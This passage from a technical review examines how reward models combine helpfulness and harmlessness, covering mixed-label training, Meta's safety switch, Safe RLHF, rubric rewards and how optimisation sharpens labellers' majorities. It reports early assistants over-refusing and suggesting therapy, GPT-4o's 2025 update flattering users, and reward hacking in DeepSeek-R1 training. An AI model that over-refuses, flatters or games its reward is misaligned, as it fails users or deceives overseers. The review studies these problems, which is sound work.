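The mixed model averaged 0.57 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on the harmlessness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the two objectives interfere with each other, and that the mixed model loses the finer skills a model learns from each objective alone.

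Some of the lowest values have a different explanation, which is that the mixed models had the same systematic fault as the helpfulness-only models. In one adversarial task, the wrong response looks helpful but doesn't follow the instruction properly. The harmlessness-only models got 74% of these pairs right, the helpfulness-only models 23% and the mixed models 21%. The mixed models' retention was 0.24, while random guessing would give 0.5. The items that either single-objective model gets right must make up at least 74% of the test, so even an exact copy of the helpfulness-only model would have a retention of at most about $23/74$, or 0.31.

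It is also doubtful that the harmlessness-only models had a skill worth keeping. On an easy task that pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from the much weaker Alpaca 7B, they scored the better answer higher only 18% of the time. A tendency to score the less impressive answer higher would produce both this 18% and the 74% on the adversarial task. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret the 74% as robustness against deceptive responses, but a model with that robustness should not fail the easy comparisons.

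Across the 17 helpfulness tasks, the mixed models differ in accuracy from the helpfulness-only models by an average of 2.3 points, while the helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models are 29 points apart. An even compromise would put the mixed models about midway between the two. The helpfulness labels may dominate because there are more of them. Bai and colleagues count about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF.

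Dominance of the helpfulness standard can't explain the results on the harmlessness tasks, however. When the right choice was to refuse an offensive request, the mixed models were right 87% of the time, compared with 19% for the helpfulness-only models and 99% for the harmlessness-only models. A model that applied the helpfulness standard everywhere would have failed this task. The mixed models seem to apply the helpfulness standard to ordinary prompts and something closer to the harmlessness standard to recognisably offensive ones.

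### Whether the scores adapt to the prompt

XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting excessive caution in chat models, allows a more direct check. It contains unsafe prompts that a model should refuse and safe prompts that include alarming words. If a reward model ignores the prompt and scores the refusal above the answer in a fixed share of pairs, say 80%, it will be right on 80% of the unsafe prompts and 20% of the safe ones. The average of the two accuracies is 50% whatever the share.

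The single-objective models came close to this, with the helpfulness-only models averaging 51% and the harmlessness-only models 52%. The mixed models were right on 86% of the unsafe prompts and 64% of the safe ones, an average of 75%. On a similar pair of tests from another benchmark, RM-Bench, the three groups averaged 50%, 54% and 71%, in the same order. Training on conflicting labels therefore taught the mixed models to score refusals differently for different prompts, which neither set of labels taught on its own.

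The results also vary with model size. The first two columns below show accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons. The first gives the average accuracy of the two single-objective models, each tested on its own kind of label, and the second gives the accuracy of the mixed model, tested on both kinds.

| Starting model | Single-objective models | Mixed model | Mixed model on XSTest, average of unsafe and safe prompts |
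|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million | 70.5% | 64.4% | 67.9% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.5% | 68.5% | 78.5% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.1% | 73.2% | 83.1% |
| GPT-2 Small | 69.7% | 64.9% | 71.5% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 71.7% | 68.2% | 75.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 70.6% | 64.7% | 73.9% |

In the SmolLM2 family, the loss from mixing the labels falls from about 6 points to about 1 as the models get larger. The GPT-2 models show no steady trend, and results for GPT-2 Large trained on mixed labels varied a good deal between seeds. In Anthropic's experiments, which included models of up to 52 billion parameters, mixing also did less harm to larger models, so the interference in the smallest models is poor evidence about the reward models that developers use for commercial chat models. The 54 models are also not fully independent, because they come from six starting points and one dataset. They can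 still show that two opposed standards can coexist in one reward model when the prompts indicate which applies. HH-RLHF is unusually favourable for this, because prompts seldom indicate labellers' tastes so clearly.

Even here, the mixed models adapted only partly. They were right on 87% of offensive requests but only 42% of dangerous ones, perhaps because questions about how to do something dangerous resemble ordinary requests for instructions. The largest SmolLM2 model was right on 95% of offensive requests and 69% of dangerous ones.

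### Weaker scores and shared neurons

Even when a mixed model chose correctly, its scores were closer to zero than those of the single-objective models. Tanwar and Atanasova attribute this to a loss of confidence caused by the conflict. Some loss would be appropriate, since a model that can't fully determine which standard applies should predict a more even vote. Bai and colleagues found that their mixed models were slightly under-confident, as labellers chose the higher-scoring response a little more often than the scores predicted. This suggests that mixing can shrink score differences somewhat more than the labels warrant.

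To find the source of the interference, Tanwar and Atanasova looked at individual neurons, the units inside the network whose activity changes with the text. For each single-objective model, they picked the 10% of neurons most active on its own kind of data. The two sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets with the same distribution across layers. Setting the shared neurons to zero in the mixed model lowered accuracy by 10 points on the harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on the helpfulness tasks. Doing the same to the neurons in only one set lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

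They then replaced the activity of the shared neurons in the mixed model with values from the helpfulness-only model, and separately with values from the harmlessness-only model. A task scored +1 if both replacements changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect. Scores averaged −0.50 on the harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. On the helpfulness tasks they averaged −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons.

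Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the objectives compete for the same neurons. Their evidence comes almost entirely from the harmlessness tasks, where the two single-objective models behave in nearly opposite ways. If a neuron responds to whether a text is a refusal, one model will have learned to use it to raise the score and the other to lower it, so importing its activity from each model should push the results in opposite directions. A mixed model could use the same neuron without conflict if other parts of the network determined, from the prompt, whether it should raise or lower the score. The experiment shows that the two objectives depend on shared neurons, but not that sharing them causes the errors. At 1.7 billion parameters, mixing the objectives reduces performance only slightly, which suggests that a large enough network can share neurons between them without much loss.

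### Rankings of larger models on the two goals

If helpfulness and harmlessness were also hard to combine in larger systems, models that judge one well should tend to judge the other badly. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 systems on 37 kinds of request for help and 12 kinds of harmful request. Some were trained reward models, and others were general chat models asked to judge responses. The harmlessness tests cover more than whether a response refuses, and sometimes require choosing the better of two harmless responses.

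In the harder version of the test, a system has to rank the best response in a list above all the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on helpfulness, with 70.5%, and twelfth on harmlessness, with 51.8%. Eurus-RM-7B, a reward model trained for difficult reasoning, came second on helpfulness and eleventh on harmlessness. Starling-RM-34B came second on harmlessness, with 67.4%, but ranked much lower on helpfulness, with 60.4%.

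These reversals are exceptions. GPT-4o did well on both goals, and the weakest systems did badly on both. In the simpler test, which compares two responses at a time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on helpfulness and fourth on harmlessness, and the rank correlation between the two goals across all 19 systems was about 0.69. A system's general ability to judge text apparently affects its results more than any trade-off between the goals.

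The comparison has its own bias, because GPT-4 supplied the correct answers and a related model, GPT-4o, came first overall. GPT-4 agreed with human judges on 75% of a sample of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs. The systems also differ in size, training data and method, so a system may score poorly on harmlessness simply because its developers trained it on few harmlessness labels.

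## Training with several reward models at once

Developers who want a chat model to be both helpful and harmless can train a separate reward model for each goal instead of training one on both kinds of label. Many recent pipelines also add written criteria and automatic checks. Policy training still has to favour some responses over others, so developers must combine the separate judgements at some point.

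### One reward model and too many refusals

For its 2022 assistant, Anthropic combined the two goals from the start by training a single reward model on both kinds of label. Bai and colleagues then trained the policy on that model's score with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001). The KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the score. A 0.1-point advantage raises the predicted chance of winning a comparison only from 50% to 52.5%, and the researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

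Many of the early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. The policy's scores on harmlessness prompts had reached the top of the range found in the training comparisons, while its scores on helpfulness prompts were still in the ordinary range.

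Refusing is easy to learn, because the policy only has to recognise a harmful request and write something like "I can't answer that". The data also contained few sophisticated replies to harmful requests beyond the first turn, because labellers in the harmlessness collection continued each conversation with the more harmful response. The researchers had hoped for a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator".

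They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in policy training. In theory this should make no difference, because the best policy for a given prompt depends only on the scores of responses to that prompt. But a single network produces all the responses, and behavior it learns on one kind of prompt can spread to others. The mix of prompts therefore acts as another weight between the two goals, even though it isn't in the reward formula.

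### Two reward models and a switch

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its Llama 2 chat models, describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Meta's researchers reasoned that each would have an easier task than a single model, which would have to tell adversarial prompts from safe ones as well as pick the better response.

Meta did not separate the data completely. The helpfulness model also learned from some safety labels, and about a tenth of the safety model's data consisted of helpfulness comparisons. This may be why the two models disagreed less than one might expect. On Meta's safety comparisons, the safety model was right 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. On the helpfulness comparisons, the safety model was right 56.2% of the time and the helpfulness model 63.2%. Anthropic's single-objective models, by contrast, did much worse than chance on the opposite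 kind of label. Meta compared its two models with each other and with outside systems, but not with a pooled model of the same size, so these figures don't show how much the separation helped.

For policy training, Meta combined the safety score $R_s$ and the helpfulness score $R_h$, both between 0 and 1, with a rule:

$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a safety tag or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

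The tag marks prompts that might lead to unsafe responses. The researchers then converted the result to log-odds, rescaled it and subtracted the usual KL penalty.

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and the policy can either answer in detail or refuse. The invented scores below show how the rule works.

| | Detailed answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 0.60 | 0.95 |
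| Helpfulness score | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Combined score if the prompt has no tag | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Combined score if the prompt has a safety tag | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The tag alone decides which response wins. If the detailed answer's safety score were 0.10, below the threshold, it would lose to the refusal even without a tag, because the refusal scores 0.20. But if the refusal's helpfulness score were only 0.05, the detailed answer would win even though the rule had flagged it as unsafe. This can happen because the rule compares one response's safety score with another's helpfulness score, and the two may not be on the same scale.

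A fixed threshold also relies on a safety score of 0.15 meaning much the same for every prompt. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot ensure this. When Meta checked the threshold on its safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses scored that low.

### A reward, a cost and a multiplier

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, treated harmlessness as a limit on the pursuit of helpfulness. Their labellers first marked each response as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm, and then ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model $R$ and the harmlessness rankings a cost model $C$, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. The cost model's loss for a pair is

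$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the more harmful response and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, which gives the costs a common zero point across prompts that comparisons alone would not provide.

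Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. That is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

A larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the limit by setting how heavily harm counts against reward. Training alternates between improving the policy on $R - \lambda C$ and adjusting $\lambda$, which rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

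In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, and the other gives a full, well-organised answer. Suppose the refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2, while the answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2. Their combined scores are

$$\text{refusal: } 1 + 2\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{answer: } 3 - 2\lambda$$

The answer wins when $\lambda$ is below 0.5 and the refusal wins when it is above.

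The limit applies to the average cost, so a policy that gives the harmful answer half the time is acceptable if $d = 0$, because its average cost is zero. With $d = 1$, it may give that answer up to a quarter of the time. In real training the average covers all prompts, so very safe replies to some prompts can offset a harmful reply to another.

The paper reports that after three rounds of training with this method, people judged Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, both more helpful and more harmless than before. It also reports that adjusting $\lambda$ during training balanced the two goals better than fixed weights did.

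### One score per response

The simplest way to combine two reward models is a weighted sum, $w_1R_1 + w_2R_2$. Like Meta's rule, it takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Once $\lambda$ has settled, $R - \lambda C$ does the same. In the serial killer example with $d = 1$, if the starting model gives each response half of the time and β is 0.1, $\lambda$ settles at about 0.53. A policy trained from the start on the single score $R - 0.53C$ would give the harmful answer a quarter of the time, just like the policy trained with the limit.

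A single reward model that reproduced these combined scores exactly could replace the separate models without changing the best policy. We therefore can't infer how many objectives the policy has from the number of reward models. Training each reward model has also already averaged any disagreement between labellers that the prompt doesn't explain.

Separate models let developers choose the balance between the goals by weighting each model's score, and change it later without collecting new labels. In a pooled model, the balance depends partly on how many labels of each kind the developers happened to collect. Equal weights may not give the goals equal influence, however, because the spread of each model's scores also matters. If two responses typically differ by 3 points in helpfulness and 0.3 in harmlessness, a sum with equal weights will nearly always favor the more helpful response.

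A judge that compares responses directly can still give each one a single score. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a judge that compares each response with a fixed reference response and estimates its chance of winning. Ranking responses by that chance can give different results depending on the reference. In the cycle of goldfish poems, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, poem A scores highest if B is the reference, but poem B scores highest if C is the reference.

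### Standards that depend on the prompt

A single score can still contain more than one standard if the standard depends on the prompt. In Meta's rule, the safety tag selects the standard, so the best policy may favour refusals on tagged prompts and detailed answers elsewhere. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a similar switch in the training of DeepSeek's reasoning model. Each general query belonged to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and the matching reward model scored the responses. Their formula for the whole reward looks like a plain sum:

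$$\text{Reward} = \text{Reward}_{\text{reasoning}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{general}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{language}}$$

The reasoning reward applied to mathematics, coding and logic problems, and the general reward applied to other queries, so the two seldom competed. Only the language term, which rewarded the model for reasoning in the user's language, applied to both kinds of data. It made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

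The policy sees the prompt but not the tag or the name of the dataset, so, like a pooled reward model, it can distinguish the two standards only where the wording of the prompt indicates which one applies.

Some developers now train separate policies for different subjects and merge them afterwards. According to *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi trained specialist "teacher" models with rewards suited to each domain and then trained one student model on their guidance. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage with this kind of distillation, using more than ten teachers. The student $\pi$ writes responses and learns to match the teachers' probabilities by minimising

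$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is a teacher and $w_i$ its weight.

If several teachers guide the student on the same prompt, this amounts to adding their rewards. With weights that sum to 1, the best student multiplies the teachers' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result. Suppose one teacher writes the rhyming goldfish poem 90% of the time and the joking one 10%, while another writes them 20% and 80% of the time. With equal weights, the student writes the rhyming poem 60% of the time. If each teacher is the best policy for its own reward $r_i$, with the same starting model and β, the student is

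$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

which is also the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. Real teachers meet these conditions only roughly.

If the student learns mathematics from the mathematics teacher and code from the coding teacher, as DeepSeek intends, the standards stay separate. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that developers must still decide which teacher is relevant to a prompt, how much weight to give it and what to do when teachers conflict.

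### Weights that change during training

Training may also use different scores at different times. In Safe RLHF, the multiplier that sets the penalty for harm changes until it settles. DeepSeek-R1's second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and Guo and colleagues used preference-based rewards only in the last 400. They had found that longer training on those rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the reward model's mistakes.

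If training continued until the policy was optimal for the final score, the earlier reward weights would not affect the result. Developers usually stop well before that, so a policy may keep behaviors it learned when another signal dominated. This makes the outcome depend on the order of training, but it doesn't teach the policy when each behavior is appropriate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

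OpenAI has described what can happen when developers add a reward signal. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it trains models with many reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update discussed there added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and OpenAI said such feedback can favour agreeable responses. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

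A new signal can have this effect even if the existing reward model stays exactly the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.5 points above a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering reply 1.5 points higher. If $w$ is the weight on user feedback, the candid reply leads by

$$0.5 - 1.5w$$

so the flattering reply wins once $w$ exceeds one third. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish its weights.

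Choosing between the two signals based on the prompt would not have resolved this conflict, because both can apply to the same reply. The results of OpenAI's standard tests and user trials had looked positive. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

OpenAI gave this explanation after the fact. It had changed several things at once and also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases. It did not publish an experiment that removed only the user-feedback signal, so we don't know how much of the change in behavior that signal caused.

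### Rubrics, written principles and automatic checks

By 2024, developers had begun to add signals other than reward models. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two kinds of reward. One came from checking mathematics answers against rules and running code on test cases. The other came from a reward model, which scored everything else, including creative writing. The reward model's preference data included the reasoning behind each judgement, to make the model harder to exploit.

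Since then, many developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria for a good response. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual formula:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Here $s(c_k,x,y)$ is the response's score on criterion $c_k$, often from a language model judge, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. Shan and Shao treat written principles, such as those in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, as the general case because the same principles apply to every prompt, while a rubric can be specific to one. Some methods keep the scores separate or turn them into preference labels, but the standard approach adds up the weighted scores before training the policy.

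Rubrics make the compromise easier to inspect, since anyone with the formula can see how much clarity counts against completeness. They also move the decision earlier. When labellers compare two poems about goldfish, their votes determine how much rhyme matters relative to humour. With a rubric, whoever writes the criteria and weights decides this before anyone reads a poem. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the method depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

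Recent reports describe several ways of combining rubrics with other signals. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines scores from prompt-specific rubrics, general criteria and code into a single reward. *AgentOmnia* (2026) trains models to carry out tasks with tools, and a router sends each attempt to an automatic check, a rubric or both, each of which gives a score of 0 or 1. StepFun's pipeline includes a veto that sets the reward to zero for any response with fabricated citations or overconfident claims.

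*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is one of the few reports that give the ratio used to combine rewards. The team trained a model to predict what a digital environment will do next. A judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the team multiplied the average by five. For some of the data, a program also checked the prediction and gave it 0 or 25. The team combined the judge's score and the program's score at nine to one. If these are weights on the two scores, failing the check lowers the reward by 2.5 points, and losing one point on one criterion lowers it by 0.9. A prediction that fails the check can therefore earn more than one that passes if the judge gives it three more points in total across the five criteria.

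### How much human labels still count

None of these reports gives the share of the final reward that comes from human preference labels, but several describe a smaller or less direct role for them. DeepSeek dropped its conventional reward models for DeepSeek-V4. On tasks that are hard to check, the policy itself judges responses using rubrics, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this needed only a minimal set of human annotations. The judgements must still be converted into numbers, because the training method compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt.

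For DeepSeek-R1, the helpfulness comparisons came from prompting another model, DeepSeek-V3. Where no reliable reward was available, Guo and colleagues used human annotators to create example responses and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, combines automatic rules with two types of reward model and adds responses written by human experts as examples of good style. Its developers had observed that training only on model-written text tends to produce verbose, formulaic answers. The experts influence the policy through their writing, without any preference comparison between two responses.

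Some developers still use comparisons. StepFun trained its judge on curated preference pairs with a loss similar to the Bradley–Terry loss, though it is unclear from the description whether people or models chose the winners. The GPT-4o update also relied on ratings from ordinary users.

Preference rewards can also have a large effect when used for a small share of training. They were active for less than a quarter of the training stage between the last intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1 and the final one. Over that stage, the model's score rose from 62.1% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6% to 92.3% on ArenaHard, two benchmarks meant to reflect users' preferences, but only from 78.1% to 79.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. General instructions entered training at the same time as the preference rewards, so the rewards may not account for all of the gain. Both preference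 benchmarks also use language models as judges, which may favour the same kinds of answers as the model that labelled R1's training data.

### What developers choose to report

Few comparisons isolate the effect of combining rewards. Shan and Shao observe that developers often document only part of their production practices. A report may list the reward signals but leave out how they were weighted, where they conflicted and which versions failed. The most detailed recent accounts also come mainly from Chinese developers of open-weight models, and other companies may work differently.

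StepFun ran one controlled test of its reward system over 450 training steps, and found that judging answers to science and mathematics questions with a model worked 2% better on average than a standard automatic checker. This helps with choosing a checker but not with weighing helpfulness against safety. Dai and colleagues come closer by comparing fixed and adjustable weights, but they used a model with 7 billion parameters. To find out whether separate reward models change the policy's objectives, researchers would have to train the same starting model on the same labels twice, once with a pooled reward model and once with separate ones, and compare how the two policies behave when the goals conflict.

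## What optimisation does to narrow majorities and wrong labels

The policy's behaviour also depends on how strongly training optimises for the score, whether the score comes from one reward model or several. At the settings developers commonly use, the best policy gives the labellers' majority choice almost every time, often even when the majority is small, instead of giving each answer in proportion to its votes.

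### From vote shares to the policy's odds

Suppose that a share $p$ of labellers prefer response A to response B. A reward model fit to this pair scores A higher by $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by the exponential of its score divided by β, so the odds of A against B are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

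Training multiplies the policy's original odds by the odds of the vote raised to the power $1/\beta$. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved an equivalent formula, which also holds for DPO because the two methods share an optimum. They note that developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is between 10 and 100.

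An 80% majority has odds of 4 to 1. With β = 0.1, optimisation multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A rather than the other response by $4^{10}$, or about a million. If the starting model writes both responses equally often, the best policy writes A 99.9999% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other majorities.

| Labellers who prefer A | Policy writes A, β = 1 | Policy writes A, β = 0.1 | Policy writes A, β = 0.01 |
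|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

With β = 1 and equal starting odds, the policy matches the vote exactly. Anything smaller sharpens it.

This loss of variety comes from making the KL penalty small relative to the scores. Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty itself, which is slightly misleading, because it is the only part of the objective that restrains the policy. Without it, the policy would always choose the answer that a 51% majority prefers. Halving every score has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β, so developers who rescale their rewards before policy training also change the exponent, whether or not they mean to.

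The formula describes the end point of training, which developers seldom reach. Anthropic's β of 0.001 for its 2022 assistant implies an exponent of 1,000, and no one would expect a real training run to get that far. The formula therefore predicts the direction of change better than it predicts a finished model's exact output frequencies.

When votes form a cycle, optimisation may not sharpen them at all. If the three goldfish poems beat one another two to one in a cycle, their scores are equal and the policy keeps its starting odds however small β is. In the unequal cycle from earlier, the rhyming poem gets the highest score. With equal starting odds and β = 0.1, the best policy writes it about 93% of the time, even though 60% of labellers prefer the haiku to it.

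### Starting odds and preference collapse

The starting odds, the other factor in the formula, can also override the vote. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the policy virtually disregards a minority preference. The paper traces this collapse to a starting model that already gives one response almost no probability.

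Suppose that the starting model writes A only 1% of the time, and that 70% of labellers prefer it. With β = 1, the best policy still writes A only 2.3% of the time. Lowering β to 0.1, which strengthens the optimisation, raises the share to 98%. If only 51% of labellers prefer A, the share is 1.5% at β = 0.1 and 36% at β = 0.01, so on close questions the policy can still mostly write the answer that most labellers reject. A small β therefore lets large majorities outweigh the starting model's tendencies, but it also nearly eliminates the answers that minorities prefer.

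Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided the starting odds are in practice. They sampled pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two responses in each pair. One response was usually far more probable than the other, whereas the reward models' predicted preferences were spread much more evenly between 0 and 1. The researchers suggest that differences in probability are partly due to length. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each word or part of a word, so it falls roughly exponentially as the response gets longer.

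A model may give a one-line answer a far higher probability than any particular long answer and still write long answers most of the time, because there are so many possible long answers. Measuring that one exact text is much more probable than another therefore doesn't show that the model rarely expresses the opinion in the less probable text.

### Adding a separate reward for variety

The KL penalty combines two quantities, and Slocum and colleagues propose giving each its own weight. The entropy $H(\pi)$ measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over different responses. The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ measures how improbable the policy's responses are under the starting model. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximises

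$$\mathbb{E}[r] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

If α equals β, this is the ordinary objective. In general, the best policy's odds are the vote's odds to the power $1/\alpha$ times the starting odds to the power $\beta/\alpha$. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the vote's odds are unchanged and the starting model has less influence. In the example where the model starts by writing A 1% of the time and 70% of labellers prefer it, the policy now writes A about 60% of the time.

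The researchers compared this method with DPO in three experiments on versions of Mistral-7B, a small language model. In the first, they trained on HH-RLHF and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 new prompts. The usual way to get more varied text from a trained model is to raise its "temperature", which makes the probabilities of the possible next words more equal. Their method gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than temperature did on all nine pairs of measures, and it also beat three refined versions of temperature sampling on six of the nine. More variety still reduced quality somewhat. In one example, the researchers asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. The DPO model often reused the doctor's name and the same family relationship, and at a high temperature it produced strings of non-words.

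In the second experiment, the models had up to 128 attempts at each mathematics problem. Plain DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where repeating the most likely approach works. On the hardest problems from one set, the new method solved 10% more than DPO after 128 attempts and matched DPO's final result after 84. The third experiment used multiple-choice questions. DPO made the model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answers were right, and raising α corrected this with little change in accuracy.

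None of these three experiments compares a policy's answers with a known division of human opinion, which is the relationship the formula describes. The researchers also found that the method worked best with α between β and 1, not at the setting that would in theory reproduce the vote.

Xiao and colleagues tested a related entropy term and measured how closely the policy's odds on pairs of responses matched the reward model's predicted odds, which they used in place of people's own preferences. Their term reduced the mismatch by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. Yet the policies it produced usually had lower entropy than those from ordinary training, so a closer match on pairs did not bring more variety overall.

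### When sharpening corrects mistakes

Slocum and colleagues suggest why a large α might hurt. If labellers disagree because they make random errors, favouring the majority removes the errors, much as a majority vote would. They point to HH-RLHF, where other researchers attribute much of the disagreement to noise.

If error explains all of that disagreement, so that each labeller picks the better response 75.5% of the time, a policy trained with β = 0.1 from equal starting odds will write the better response 99.999% of the time, which makes it far more reliable than the labellers. If the disagreement reflects taste instead, the same policy will almost never write the response that about a quarter of people prefer.

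A narrow majority can also reflect indifference. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms that a person would use interchangeably. If slightly more than half of the labels happen to favour one word, the policy may use that word nearly every time. This does little harm in a single reply, but millions of replies will then contain the same word.

A narrow majority may be due to chance in who took part. If 51% of the public prefer A and developers ask 100 people, B will win the vote about 38% of the time. If 52 of the 100 choose B, then with β = 0.01 and equal starting odds, the best policy produces A about three times in 10,000, although most people prefer it. Real reward models learn from many prompts at once, which makes such chance errors less likely for common kinds of request.

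### How much random error a reward model can absorb

Random errors shrink a majority but don't reverse it until half of the labels are wrong. If a fault swaps each label with probability $s$, the recorded share $p'$ is related to the true share by

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2s)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Swapping 16% of labels reduces a 70% majority to about 64%. At β = 0.1, the best policy still produces the preferred response 99.6% of the time, down from 99.98%.

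Wu also trained reward models on copies of HH-RLHF in which the preferred and rejected responses were swapped in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of pairs. The models were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with about 2 billion. Wu measured the reward margin, which is how much higher the model scores the labellers' choice than the rejected response, averaged over unseen pairs. The margin halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for DeBERTa and about 33% for Gemma. Accuracy fell much less. DeBERTa lost 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and 4.5 points with 30%, and it fell to chance only at 50%.

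Wu concludes that the usual accuracy check conceals serious damage, but smaller score differences are partly the correct response to labels that conflict more often. By the formula above, even an ideal reward model would halve its score differences on nearly even pairs once 25% of labels were wrong, and would do so at a lower error rate on one-sided pairs. Halving the scores is equivalent to doubling β, which makes little difference to a policy already close to certain.

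The changes in individual verdicts are more worrying than the small drop in accuracy. When 10% of the training labels were swapped, the reward model gave a different verdict from the model trained on the original labels on 11% of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by less than one point, nearly as many verdicts must have changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Retraining on the same labels in a different order would presumably change some verdicts too. Most of the changes probably involve pairs with nearly equal scores, but strong optimisation makes a policy consistently favour the kind of response that scores even slightly higher. Two reward models with almost the same accuracy could therefore produce policies that behave in opposite ways on many close calls.

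According to Wu, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) found that reward models withstand random label flips at rates below 30% to 40%, which agrees with Wu's accuracy figures. Whether this counts as robustness depends on whether one cares about the average verdict or each individual verdict.

### Errors on close pairs

Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly, since people find some pairs harder to judge than others. Wu therefore selected 30% of pairs by margin and swapped their labels. Swapping the pairs with the smallest margins almost eliminated the reward signal in both models and changed DeBERTa's ranking on 40% of test pairs. Swapping those with the largest margins left most of the signal intact and changed the ranking on 23%.

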